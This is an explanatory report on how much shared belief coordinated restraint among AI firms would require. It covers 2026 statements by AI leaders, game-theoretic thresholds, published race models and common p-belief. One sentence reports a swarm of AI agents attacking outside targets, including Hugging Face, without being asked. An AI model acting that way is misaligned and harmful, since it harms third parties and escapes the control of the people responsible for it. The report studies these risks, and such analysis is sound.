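# How much shared belief coordinated restraint among AI firms requires, and how to infer firms' private expectations

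## What coordinated restraint is and which beliefs it depends on

Coordinated restraint among AI firms means that several firms building the most capable AI systems each go slower than they could, or stop, because each expects the others to do the same. That expectation distinguishes it from ordinary caution, such as halting a training run because a model has misbehaved, which a firm would do even if it had no rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is useful for analyzing these guesses about rivals. They became a practical matter in 2026, when the heads of four leading AI firms said publicly that development should slow down.

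### What the firms' leaders said in 2026

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace than he was predicting might be good, but that it would take some coordination. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought AI might outdo humans at everything within a year or two, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten years. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied, according to the forum's transcript, that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" the two of them could work that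 out.

Hassabis went further on another panel. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei wanted a slower pace but not a pause. In November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

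Employees took the next step on 28 July, when staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) named Amodei among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the tools available in case they were needed, and did not ask any firm to slow down in July. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies.

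On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each firm with employee-like access, common standards and limits on pace among firms in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators but to nothing else in the plan. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

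*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when each reply came. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival AI laboratory, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. At seven in the evening Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. He also tied the idea to his earlier proposal for an industry standards body (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*). Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though firms could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

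Four leaders endorsed a slower pace, and two of them promised to let outsiders watch. But none committed that day to a slower pace of his own. They didn't set a speed or a date, or agree to give up a training run.

The White House rejected a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given the reason on 8 September, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump then said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the firms' concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, suspected the firms of regulatory capture, meaning they wanted rules to hobble newer competitors. He told them to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But by November, Amodei could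 point to a White House accord that favoured steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

### Three beliefs that are easy to run together

A firm deciding whether to hold back has to form a view on three matters. On Saturday 12 September, four rivals came to agree on one of them. Their posts that day were mainly about how dangerous the technology is and how near it is.

Many people in the industry have said publicly how dangerous they think the AI race is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios quoted both. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, thinks such fears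 are overblown. A firm's view of the danger determines how bad it thinks it would be if every firm raced, and so how much it thinks there is to gain if every firm held back. But that view does not settle what the firm should do, because a firm that thinks the race may be deadly, and is sure its rivals will race regardless, can coherently decide that staying in front is the least bad option.

A firm's belief about what rivals will do is therefore a separate belief, and Bessent's remark was only about that. It can also differ from one rival to another. At Davos Amodei was very confident about Hassabis and doubtful about any deal with China, and in his September essay he connects the two by arguing that firms in democracies can slow only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. Two leaders who sincerely endorse pacing can still be wrong about what the other will do over the next six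 months, because they may mean different things by it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built. Amodei's version is that firms take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming it. Musk's remark about withholding capabilities concerns release, so a firm could honour it to the letter while continuing its research at full speed.

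The belief that gets the least attention is what a firm's rivals believe about it. Suppose Anthropic is convinced that OpenAI would gladly slow down if it expected Anthropic to, but OpenAI reads Amodei's essay as a commercial manoeuvre, as Sacks did. OpenAI then expects Anthropic to race, so it races. Anthropic foresees this and races too. Neither firm wants to race or has misjudged the technology. They race because of a higher-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes. Amodei could learn something about Musk's view of the danger from the words "Dario is right", but very little about what Musk's engineers would do next and nothing about what Musk expected of Anthropic.

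Keeping the three apart also shows what some public positions leave out. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is talking about rivals. He also calls it undesirable, on the grounds that rivals would get ahead, that the benefits of AI are too great to put off, and that firms can build it safely. This leaves unclear whether he would still object if rivals paused too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked him to state whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. If his answer is no, then no assurance about others' conduct would lead Anthropic to pause, although it might still lead Anthropic to slow down.

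### Two games that look alike

Two bakeries on the same street open seven days a week, but both owners would like Sundays off. If both close on Sundays, people buy their bread on Saturday and neither shop loses much. If only one closes, its customers go to the other, and some of them never come back.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Both bakeries opening is an equilibrium, because an owner who closes alone loses trade. Both closing is also an equilibrium if neither owner would gain by opening while the other stays closed.

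Suppose each baker would open on Sunday if the other closed, to take the whole street's custom. Each then opens whatever the other does, and both work Sundays for about the same trade they would have had if both had closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each would rather have the day off than the extra takings, provided the other shop is also closed. Both closing is then an equilibrium, as is both opening. This is a coordination game known as an assurance game or stag hunt. The outcome depends on what each baker expects the other to do. If each expects the other to open, both could keep opening every Sunday for twenty years even though both would rather close.

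In the coordination game, a baker closes if confident enough that the rival will too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a baker opens even when certain that the rival will close. Changing that result takes something other than confidence, such as a by-law, a contract with a penalty, or the prospect that opening this Sunday will end the rival's cooperation on every later one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the prisoner's dilemma to the AI firms, and Transformer did the same after Davos. Both outlets described a situation in which everyone might be better off slowing down together but nobody wants to slow down alone. That description fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Telling them apart requires knowing what a firm would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, and executives are seldom asked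 that. Hassabis was asked something close to it at Davos, and his answer, "I think so", is what a player in a coordination game would say. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests a prisoner's dilemma, because that kind of prize is easiest to win when everyone else has stopped. Bessent's reason for not pausing was that China would not, which, taken literally, leaves open what he would want if China did.

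A firm is also less unified than a baker, since its chief executive might prefer the free Sunday while its investors prefer the takings. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was heading for a possibly record-breaking share offering when Amodei wrote his essay, and that OpenAI had only just put off its own for the year. The claim that the firms are in a coordination game is therefore an assumption, though the leaders' own words give it some support. If it is false, there is no point in calculating how confident the firms need to be.

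### Whether the problem is easier than it looks

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people give up on coordination too early. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, April 2026), she notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, yet all four are racing to build it. She doubts that a mutual pause would fail if they discussed it and agreed to one, and suggests they could bring in the other people needed and work out how to verify it. She acknowledges that one of those people is the leader of China, but questions whether reaching him is the real obstacle. It seems to her that the four, who are unusually rich, clever and persuasive, have not been trying very hard.

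Nearly all of this is posed as questions, so it shifts the burden of proof more than it shows that a deal is available. But part of it has since been tested. In September the four endorsed a common direction within nine hours, and Business Today reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been in talks on safety and a standards body. Getting the principals to talk was evidently not the obstacle. Their agreement contained no commitment to slow down, which could mean either that the rest is hard or that Grace is right about the effort.

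A firm can hold back alone for a while, but the longer it does, the more money and position it loses to its rivals, and at some point it will stop holding back. OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. No rival had to agree to that. But a two-week pause is short, and OpenAI went on to release Astra to great fanfare, so the episode is poor evidence about whether a firm could hold back for a year. The usual objection that no firm can brake alone is therefore too strong. It also doesn't answer Grace, who was writing about four people braking together.

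Other objections to Grace are stronger. The four do not control everyone who matters. According to the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable, especially between countries, though the essay does see the narrow supply chain for AI computing power as a source of leverage. A chief executive's authority also depends partly on investors who expect growth. And antitrust law restricts what competitors may promise one another. Amodei asked for a waiver, while Altman said the day after the essay that OpenAI need not wait for one to begin its safety work.

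The assurance a firm needs also depends on how much it would give up. According to ABC News, Amodei ranked the possible deals with China by difficulty: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses is the most feasible, testing before release is harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still. But he argued that even the speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". If so, a firm could accept it on weaker assurances than it would need to stop altogether.

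### How much belief, and how anyone could tell

Anyone judging whether a proposed slowdown could hold still has to ask how confident the firms need to be that the others will show restraint, and how a rival or an outsider could find out whether they are that confident.

Public statements are a poor guide to what AI firms privately think, and they can mislead in both directions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said in a post quoted in Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* that executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in Axios that technology companies say one thing publicly and pay lobbyists to work for the opposite. Coxon and Bores could both be right about the same firm, because a firm can fear the technology and still be unwilling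 to accept limits on it.

This report first estimates how much shared belief restraint requires, so that firms' actual expectations can be compared with that figure. It begins with how confident a single firm must be, then covers how far beliefs about other firms' beliefs must extend, how distrust and slow detection change the answer, how people behave in experiments on such games, and how rivals can lawfully come to expect restraint from each other. It then uses firms' investment, computing contracts, board decisions and hiring to infer what they privately expect, and adds market prices as an outside view. Finally, it combines this evidence and tests whether it is strong enough to support a conclusion.

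## Working out how confident each firm must be

The simplest case has two firms that choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. Each firm's payoff is a number for how much it values the outcome, counting money, safety and anything else it cares about. The payoff is *a* if both firms restrain, *b* if the firm restrains alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race.

Suppose the firm thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth pa + (1 − p)b on average, and racing is worth pc + (1 − p)d. Restraint pays as long as it is worth at least as much as racing, which means

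p ≥ (d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c))

The fraction on the right is the required belief, the lowest probability that its rival will hold back at which the firm does at least as well by holding back as by racing. The term d − b is what the firm loses by holding back while its rival races, and a − c is what it gains by holding back rather than racing when its rival also holds back. Suppose one of the two bakers would lose £300 by closing alone on a Sunday, but values closing together at £100 more than opening while the other is closed. That baker must be at least 75% sure that the other will close for closing to be worthwhile.

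In the prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than a and d is larger than b. The fraction then does not fall between 0 and 1, so no amount of confidence is enough.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the same comparison for AI companies deciding whether to keep up their spending on safety. They list five things that make cooperation more attractive to a company. One is trust, which is p. The other four are changes in the payoffs: more to gain if both sides cooperate, less to lose from cooperating when the other side defects, less to gain from defecting when the other side cooperates, and a worse result if everybody defects. They add that trust and payoffs affect each other, since a company that stands to gain more from cooperating is also easier to trust.

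### A worked example

In a simple example, two AI firms each choose whether to restrain or race. If both restrain, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 14 and the other gets 4. If both race, each gets 8. But if at least one firm races, there is a probability x of a disaster that wipes out both firms' payoffs. A firm that races also spends 0.5 on extra chips and staff, whether or not the disaster happens.

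Racing alone is then worth 14(1 − x) − 0.5, restraining alone 4(1 − x), and racing together 8(1 − x) − 0.5. In the formula, d − b is 3.5 − 4x and a − c is 14x − 3.5, so the required belief is (3.5 − 4x) / (10x).

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Required belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 | none is enough |
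| 30% | 10 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 77% |
| 40% | 10 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 47.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 30% |

The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger from racing is below 25%, and in a coordination game if it is higher, even though the prizes are the same and neither firm is more altruistic. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous racing is.

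Above 87.5%, the required belief falls below zero, so a firm would hold back even if it were sure its rival was racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the weaker point that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

### When the firms disagree about the danger

Each firm works out its required belief from its own estimate of x, which its rival need not share. Suppose one firm puts the chance of disaster at 50% and the other at 30%. The more worried firm will restrain if it is at least 30% sure that the calmer one will, and the calmer firm will restrain if it is at least 77% sure that the more worried one will. If both are that sure, both restrain, even if they still disagree about x.

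Restraint fails if firms disagree too much about the risk. If two firms both put the risk at 40%, each needs to be 47.5% confident that the other will hold back. If one says 60% and the other 20%, the average is the same, but the firm at 20% will race whatever it expects of its rival. The firm at 60% needs only 18% confidence, but it will race too once it realizes that its rival will, which depends on what it believes about its rival's beliefs. A survey showing that AI leaders are worried on average is therefore weak evidence of whether restraint could hold, and it would be more useful to ask how worried the least worried firm that matters is.

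### Four firms

A firm with more than one rival must be confident that all of them will restrain. Suppose there are four firms, and a single racing rival is enough to leave a restrained firm as badly off as in the two-firm example. The required confidence at x = 40% is still 47.5%, but it now applies to all three rivals restraining. If the rivals decide independently, the firm must be about 78% confident that each will restrain, because 0.78³ is about 0.475. At x = 30% it must be 92% confident in each rival, and at x = 50% it must be 67% confident.

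Of the plausible assumptions, independence requires the most confidence in each firm. If all three rivals would follow the same government rule or copy the same firm, they would either all hold back or all race, and 47.5% confidence in the group would be enough. In September, four leaders endorsed pacing within nine hours, which suggests that they tend somewhat to move together, at least in what they post. The assumption that one firm racing would ruin restraint for everyone is also strict, because a small firm with few chips might race without harming the others much.

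### Where published models draw the line

The oldest well-known model of an AI race has no threshold of this kind. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI, and each chooses a level of precautions from none to total. Precautions slow a team down, so each team trims them in response to the others until nobody gains by trimming further. When teams are fully hostile to each other, know nothing about anyone's abilities, and can gain as much speed by skipping precautions as by being skilled, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Information about abilities generally raises the risk. The model never treats disaster as worse than losing to a rival, which limits how much fear of disaster can restrain a team.

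Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) allow for that fear in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND. They model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and only one can get there first. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

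In this model, the edge from accelerating alone is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this edge is larger than the shared cost, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. Abraham and colleagues stop at that boundary, but their payoffs also imply how sure each country must be that the other will hold back, which is the edge divided by the shared cost. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, the edge is 3. Each country must then be 50% sure of the other's restraint if the shared cost is 6, and 75% sure if it is 4.

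They assume that both countries see the risks and rewards identically, and list differing perceptions as a topic for later work. They also assume that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The running example also uses this second assumption, which may make restraint look harder than it is. If x were 40% with one firm racing but 50% with two, joining a race would add to the danger, and the required belief would drop from 47.5% to 34%.

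*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than RAND and says which side of the threshold the world is on. In its model, both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence. If only one builds it, that side wins and the other loses as much as the winner gains. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning. In either case the winner may lose control of its AI, which the essay calls doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of doom passes 10%, or 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, so the essay concludes that, by the lab leaders' own estimates, a deal with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

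That is true but weaker than it sounds, because a leader just over the line must be nearly certain that the other side will hold back. Under the essay's payoffs, where doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the chance of doom at 11% must be 90% sure of this. The required confidence falls to 63% if the chance of doom is 15%, and to 44% if it is 20%. The ratio of payoffs matters even more than the probability of doom. A leader at exactly 10% needs complete certainty if doom is 9 times as bad, but only 9% confidence if it is 99 times as bad. One reader replied that the ratio might be far lower than either, since a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging may want to win very badly. If winning is as good as doom is bad, the line is at 50%.

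The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that a side which holds back and loses is "absolutely screwed", so deterrence works only if doom is much likelier than not. The essay replies that how bad losing is doesn't affect how likely doom must be for deterrence to work. This is correct for a firm that is sure its rival will hold back, because such a firm isn't worried about losing. But most firms won't be sure, and the worse losing is, the more confident a firm must be in its rival's restraint before it holds back too. If doom has a 20% chance and is 9 times as bad as winning is good, making defeat three times worse raises the required confidence from 44% to 62%.

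Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, drawing on surveys of AI researchers, and ask how large the loss from catastrophe must be, relative to a safe win worth 1, for a moratorium to be in each state's interest. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest decided largely by capability, the model's equations give a threshold of about 1.6. Both states race if the loss is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in a coordination game, where each state is better off pausing only if it is confident enough that the other will pause too. The paper's payoffs imply that the required confidence is 79% for a loss of 2, 48% for a loss of 3 and 20% for a loss of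 5.

Roussel and colleagues seem much more hopeful than the LessWrong essay mainly because the two measure gains and losses from different baselines. At the same 15% risk, doom must be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good in the essay, but only 1.6 times as bad in Roussel and colleagues' model. The essay's baseline is a world where nobody builds superintelligence, while theirs is a world where a rival has built it safely. Measuring from what each side gets under mutual restraint raises their ratio from 1.6 to 4.2. The rest of the gap arises because a state that races alone wins 82% of the time in their model, while in the essay it always wins.

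In their model, a deal is also much harder to reach when one side is ahead. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both sides behave alike, it would join a mutual pause once the loss from catastrophe reached 0.4, but the laggard would not join until the loss reached 2.8. Between those figures, the laggard races, so the leader does too. With a still larger lead, there is a range of losses in which the leader pauses anyway and the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard has more to gain from the other side's pause, so a confident American leader may not be able to bring Chinese developers along by example.

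All three models change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game once the shared harm is large enough. Root (2026) finds a similar pattern in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His one-shot game ends in mutual sabotage, and conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential risks that build up over time.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a race. Tan compares deploying AGI first with coming second. If the first mover's AGI goes wrong, both sides suffer the same loss, so the loss cancels out and only the prize for going first remains. The algebra is right, but it leaves out the possibility that both sides wait, because Tan's race is already under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. In the terms used here,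 Tan has set p to zero. In the running example, a firm that is certain its rival will race should race too at any danger below 87.5%. Tan and RAND therefore disagree about what the players expect of each other, and a higher estimate of the danger will not settle that disagreement.

Tan also considers firms that each think the *other's* racing is the danger, a disagreement that differing estimates of x leave out. A firm that considers itself safer has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls a saviour premium. It equals the loss from disaster multiplied by how much less likely the firm thinks it is to cause one than its rival is. If the loss is 100 and the firm thinks the difference is ten percentage points, the premium is 10. The premium grows with the loss, so greater fear of disaster makes such a firm more eager to race.

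The running example gives a milder version. Suppose a firm thinks the chance of disaster is 30% if it races alone, 50% if only its rival races, and the average, 40%, if both race. Its required belief is 77%, the same as if it thought everybody's racing carried a 30% chance, so its greater fear of the rival doesn't make it more willing to hold back. Most of the leading labs justify their existence partly by saying they are more careful than the alternative, so whose racing is more dangerous may be the most important disagreement in practice. You can't infer a lab leader's view on this from their published probability of doom, because it combines the danger from their own lab with the danger from everyone else's.

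### If nobody can know the payoffs

One objection is that all these numbers are made up. Nobody knows what winning an AI race would be worth or how likely disaster is, and the modelers mostly admit it. Gan (2026), who models a pause between two countries over time in *Agreements Have a Clock*, says the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) tell readers to put little weight on anything but the order of the numbers in their payoff tables.

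The order of a firm's payoffs is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game, but it does not determine the required belief. In the running example, the four payoffs come in the same order at x = 30% as at x = 50%, yet the required belief is 77% in one case and 30% in the other. Small changes to the prizes matter just as much. With x at 40%, varying the lone racer's prize from 12 to 16 and the lone restrainer's from 2 to 6 produces required beliefs from 17.5% to 77.5%. Any claim that AI firms need to be, say, 60% sure of each other therefore depends on the payoffs assumed.

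The 25% boundary is also fragile, because it depends on the value placed on disaster. The running example sets that value at zero, which is roughly how a shareholder would see it. Someone who expects to die in the disaster would value it below zero. If disaster is valued at −21, the boundary falls from 25% to 10%.

Changing x can also reverse the advice on how to design a deal. At x = 40%, raising the lone restrainer's payoff by 2 cuts the required belief to 25%, while lowering the lone racer's prize by 2 cuts it only to 37%, so protecting a firm that restrains while others race looks more effective. At x = 30%, the same changes bring the required belief to 56% and 52% respectively, so reducing the reward for cheating looks slightly more effective.

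Other conclusions are much more robust. If every firm's racing adds equally to the danger, and a firm would rather race alongside its rival than be left behind, then more danger always lowers the required belief, whatever the prizes. The required belief always approaches 100% as the game nears the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma, so establishing that the firms are in a coordination game is not enough to establish that restraint is likely. Where one firm's racing can spoil restraint for the rest, adding independent rivals always raises the trust a firm needs in each of them.

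The same calculation can also give the largest prize for racing alone at which any level of trust could sustain a deal. With mutual restraint worth 10 and disaster worth nothing, a firm that puts x at 10% can join a deal only if that prize, before allowing for disaster, is below about 11.7. The limit is 17.5 at 40% and 21 at 50%. These limits are useful even without an exact figure for the prize. If a firm thinks disaster unlikely and talks about AI as a winner-takes-all contest, the prize is well above its limit, and reassuring it about its rivals would not help.

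## How far beliefs about beliefs must reach

In the running example, a firm that puts the danger from racing at 40% will hold back if it is at least 47.5% sure that its rival will too. The rival is making the same calculation, so higher-order beliefs also matter. Common knowledge, the extreme case, means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Restraint needs only a weaker kind of shared belief, and how hard that is to get depends mainly on whether the required confidence is above or below one half.

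### What firms must know to be in equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players have to know for their choices to form an equilibrium. They found that common knowledge matters less than many game theorists, themselves included, had written. If each player does what is best given its beliefs, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium. This is nearly true by definition, but it requires very little. Whether there are two firms or ten, if each knows the others will hold back, none needs to know that the others know this, or even what the others want.

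In practice, firms can only assign probabilities to each other's choices. For two firms, one round of knowledge is still enough. If each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the odds the other assigns to its choices, those odds form an equilibrium: each firm expects the other to make only choices that would suit that other firm. With three or more firms, the odds must be common knowledge. The firms also need a common prior, which means they disagree only because they have seen different evidence.

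The extra conditions are needed because a firm has beliefs about its rivals as a group. Suppose it thinks each of three rivals is 70% likely to hold back. If it thinks they decide independently, it puts the chance that all three hold back at 34%, and at a danger of 40% it races. If it thinks they will all do the same thing, it puts that chance at 70% and holds back. Rivals who know only its three separate figures can't tell which it will do. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a three-player case where everyone agrees about each individual player and everyone's rationality is common knowledge. Their expectations still don't form an equilibrium, because one player thinks the other two's choices are linked. Similar cases exist for any finite number of rounds of "each knows that the others know".

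These conditions guarantee an equilibrium but not restraint, since firms that all know the others will race also meet them. They also assume that firms know what their rivals will do or expect. A firm whose rival decides in private has to infer this from what the rival has learned.

### How a lost message can undo restraint

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how badly that can go. In his game, two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which game they are in, and they communicate over a slightly unreliable line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the argument with numbers, and the same steps work with the running example's payoffs.

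Alder and Birch are two invented firms, each choosing whether to race or hold back. There is a 51% chance that the danger from racing is 20%, in which case both race whatever they expect of each other. Otherwise the danger is 30%, and each firm would hold back if it were at least 77% sure that the other would too. Only Alder learns the level of danger. If it is 30%, Alder's computer emails Birch's, Birch's automatically confirms receipt, Alder's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing. Each firm sees how many messages its own computer sent before it chooses.

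If Birch receives nothing, it is 99% sure that the danger is only 20%, so it races.

Suppose Alder has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the message failed, or it arrived and Birch's confirmation failed. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the second requires one message to succeed before another fails. If the message failed, Birch is racing. Alder can therefore be at most 49.75% sure that Birch is holding back. It would need to be 77% sure to hold back itself, so it races.

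Now suppose Birch has received the message, confirmed it and heard no more. Birch knows the danger is 30% and knows that Alder knows. But there is a 50.25% chance that Birch's confirmation failed, in which case Alder is in the position just described and is racing. So Birch races. Alder, with two messages sent and one confirmation received, fears that Birch is in *that* position, and races too. The same reasoning applies after every message. Typically, about a hundred messages go out before one fails. By then each firm knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet both still race. Each gets 5.1, whereas mutual restraint would have given each 10.

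The argument fails at a danger of 40%, where the required belief is 47.5%. After one unanswered message, Alder is 49.75% sure that Birch received it, which is enough. So in one equilibrium, Alder holds back as soon as it learns of the danger, and Birch holds back as soon as it hears from Alder.

### Common p-belief

When the danger is 30%, switching off the confirmations can also restore restraint. Alder's computer then sends one message and the exchange ends, which leaves only three possible states of the world.

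| State | Chance | What Alder knows | What Birch knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is 20%, no message | 51% | Danger is 20% | No message came |
| Danger is 30%, message fails | 0.49% | Danger is 30% | No message came |
| Danger is 30%, message arrives | 48.51% | Danger is 30% | Danger is 30% |

If the message arrives, Birch is certain that Alder knows about the danger, and Alder is 99% sure that Birch knows. Both can hold back because each is more confident than the required 77%.

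*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) supplied the concept that explains this. Common p-belief is the same endless chain as common knowledge, except that each "knows" becomes "believes with probability at least p". An equivalent test avoids having to check the whole chain. Call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has. Something is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has occurred that always leads everyone to believe the thing with probability at least p. In the table, the message's arrival is 99%-evident and makes both firms certain that the danger is 30%, so it is common 99%-belief that the danger is 30%.

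Morris and Shin (2000) give the general rule in *Global Games*. If it is common p-belief that the firms face payoffs under which mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and p is at least as high as each firm's required belief, then there is an equilibrium in which they all hold back. Racing together is usually an equilibrium as well, so common p-belief makes restraint possible but not certain.

Confirmations can do harm even though they give the firms more information, because more information can reduce common belief, as Morris (1999) shows in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. In his example, two people with no evidence both think an event very likely, and each knows the other has no evidence either, so the event is common p-belief at a high p. Each then gets slightly different clues about which of many states they are in. The event is just as likely as before, but it is no longer common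 p-belief for any p of one half or more, because in each state someone worries that the other is one step closer to doubting it. This is a reason for AI firms to prefer one reliable notice to a long private exchange of assurances.

### Why a long chain of belief is not enough

Morris proves that a belief can pass every question in an endless chain, for both parties, without being common p-belief. The chain begins: does Alder think the danger is high, does Alder think Birch thinks so, does Alder think Birch thinks Alder thinks so? He calls a belief that passes every such question iterated p-belief. For any p short of certainty, and any level above one half but no higher than p, he constructs a situation in which an event is almost always iterated p-belief but never common belief at that level.

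The reason is that two things can each be likely without being likely together. In a six-state example of his, put in terms of the two firms, Birch thinks three states are equally likely. Alder believes the danger is high in two of them and believes that Birch believes it in two, but only one state is in both pairs. Birch therefore gives each statement a probability of 67%, but gives both together only 33%. If p is 60%, every belief meets the threshold when checked separately, but the joint chain fails at the third round. Restraint depends on the joint chain because Alder will hold back only if it is both worried about the danger and sufficiently sure of Birch.

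How much the difference between iterated and common belief matters depends on how complicated the situation is. A belief can be iterated at 99.9% without being common at 50.1% only if there are at least nine possible states, and Morris's construction uses about 5 × 10^13,213. Extreme cases are therefore mainly of theoretical interest, though mild ones need only six states. Someone interviewing executives about their rivals would learn more by asking about combinations of beliefs ("how likely is it that they are worried and also trust you?") than by asking ever more deeply nested questions.

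### How far firms can openly disagree

Common belief also limits disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to the same event. Monderer and Samet extended this to common p-belief, where two estimates can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1993) halved the limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. If two firms have a common prior and their estimates of the danger are common 95%-belief, the estimates can differ by at most five percentage points.

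If one firm puts the danger at 50% and a rival puts it at 30%, their estimates can be common p-belief only up to p = 80%, barely above the 77% that the rival needs. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove similar limits for a different version of almost-common knowledge, including when people exchange their estimates over a noisy channel.

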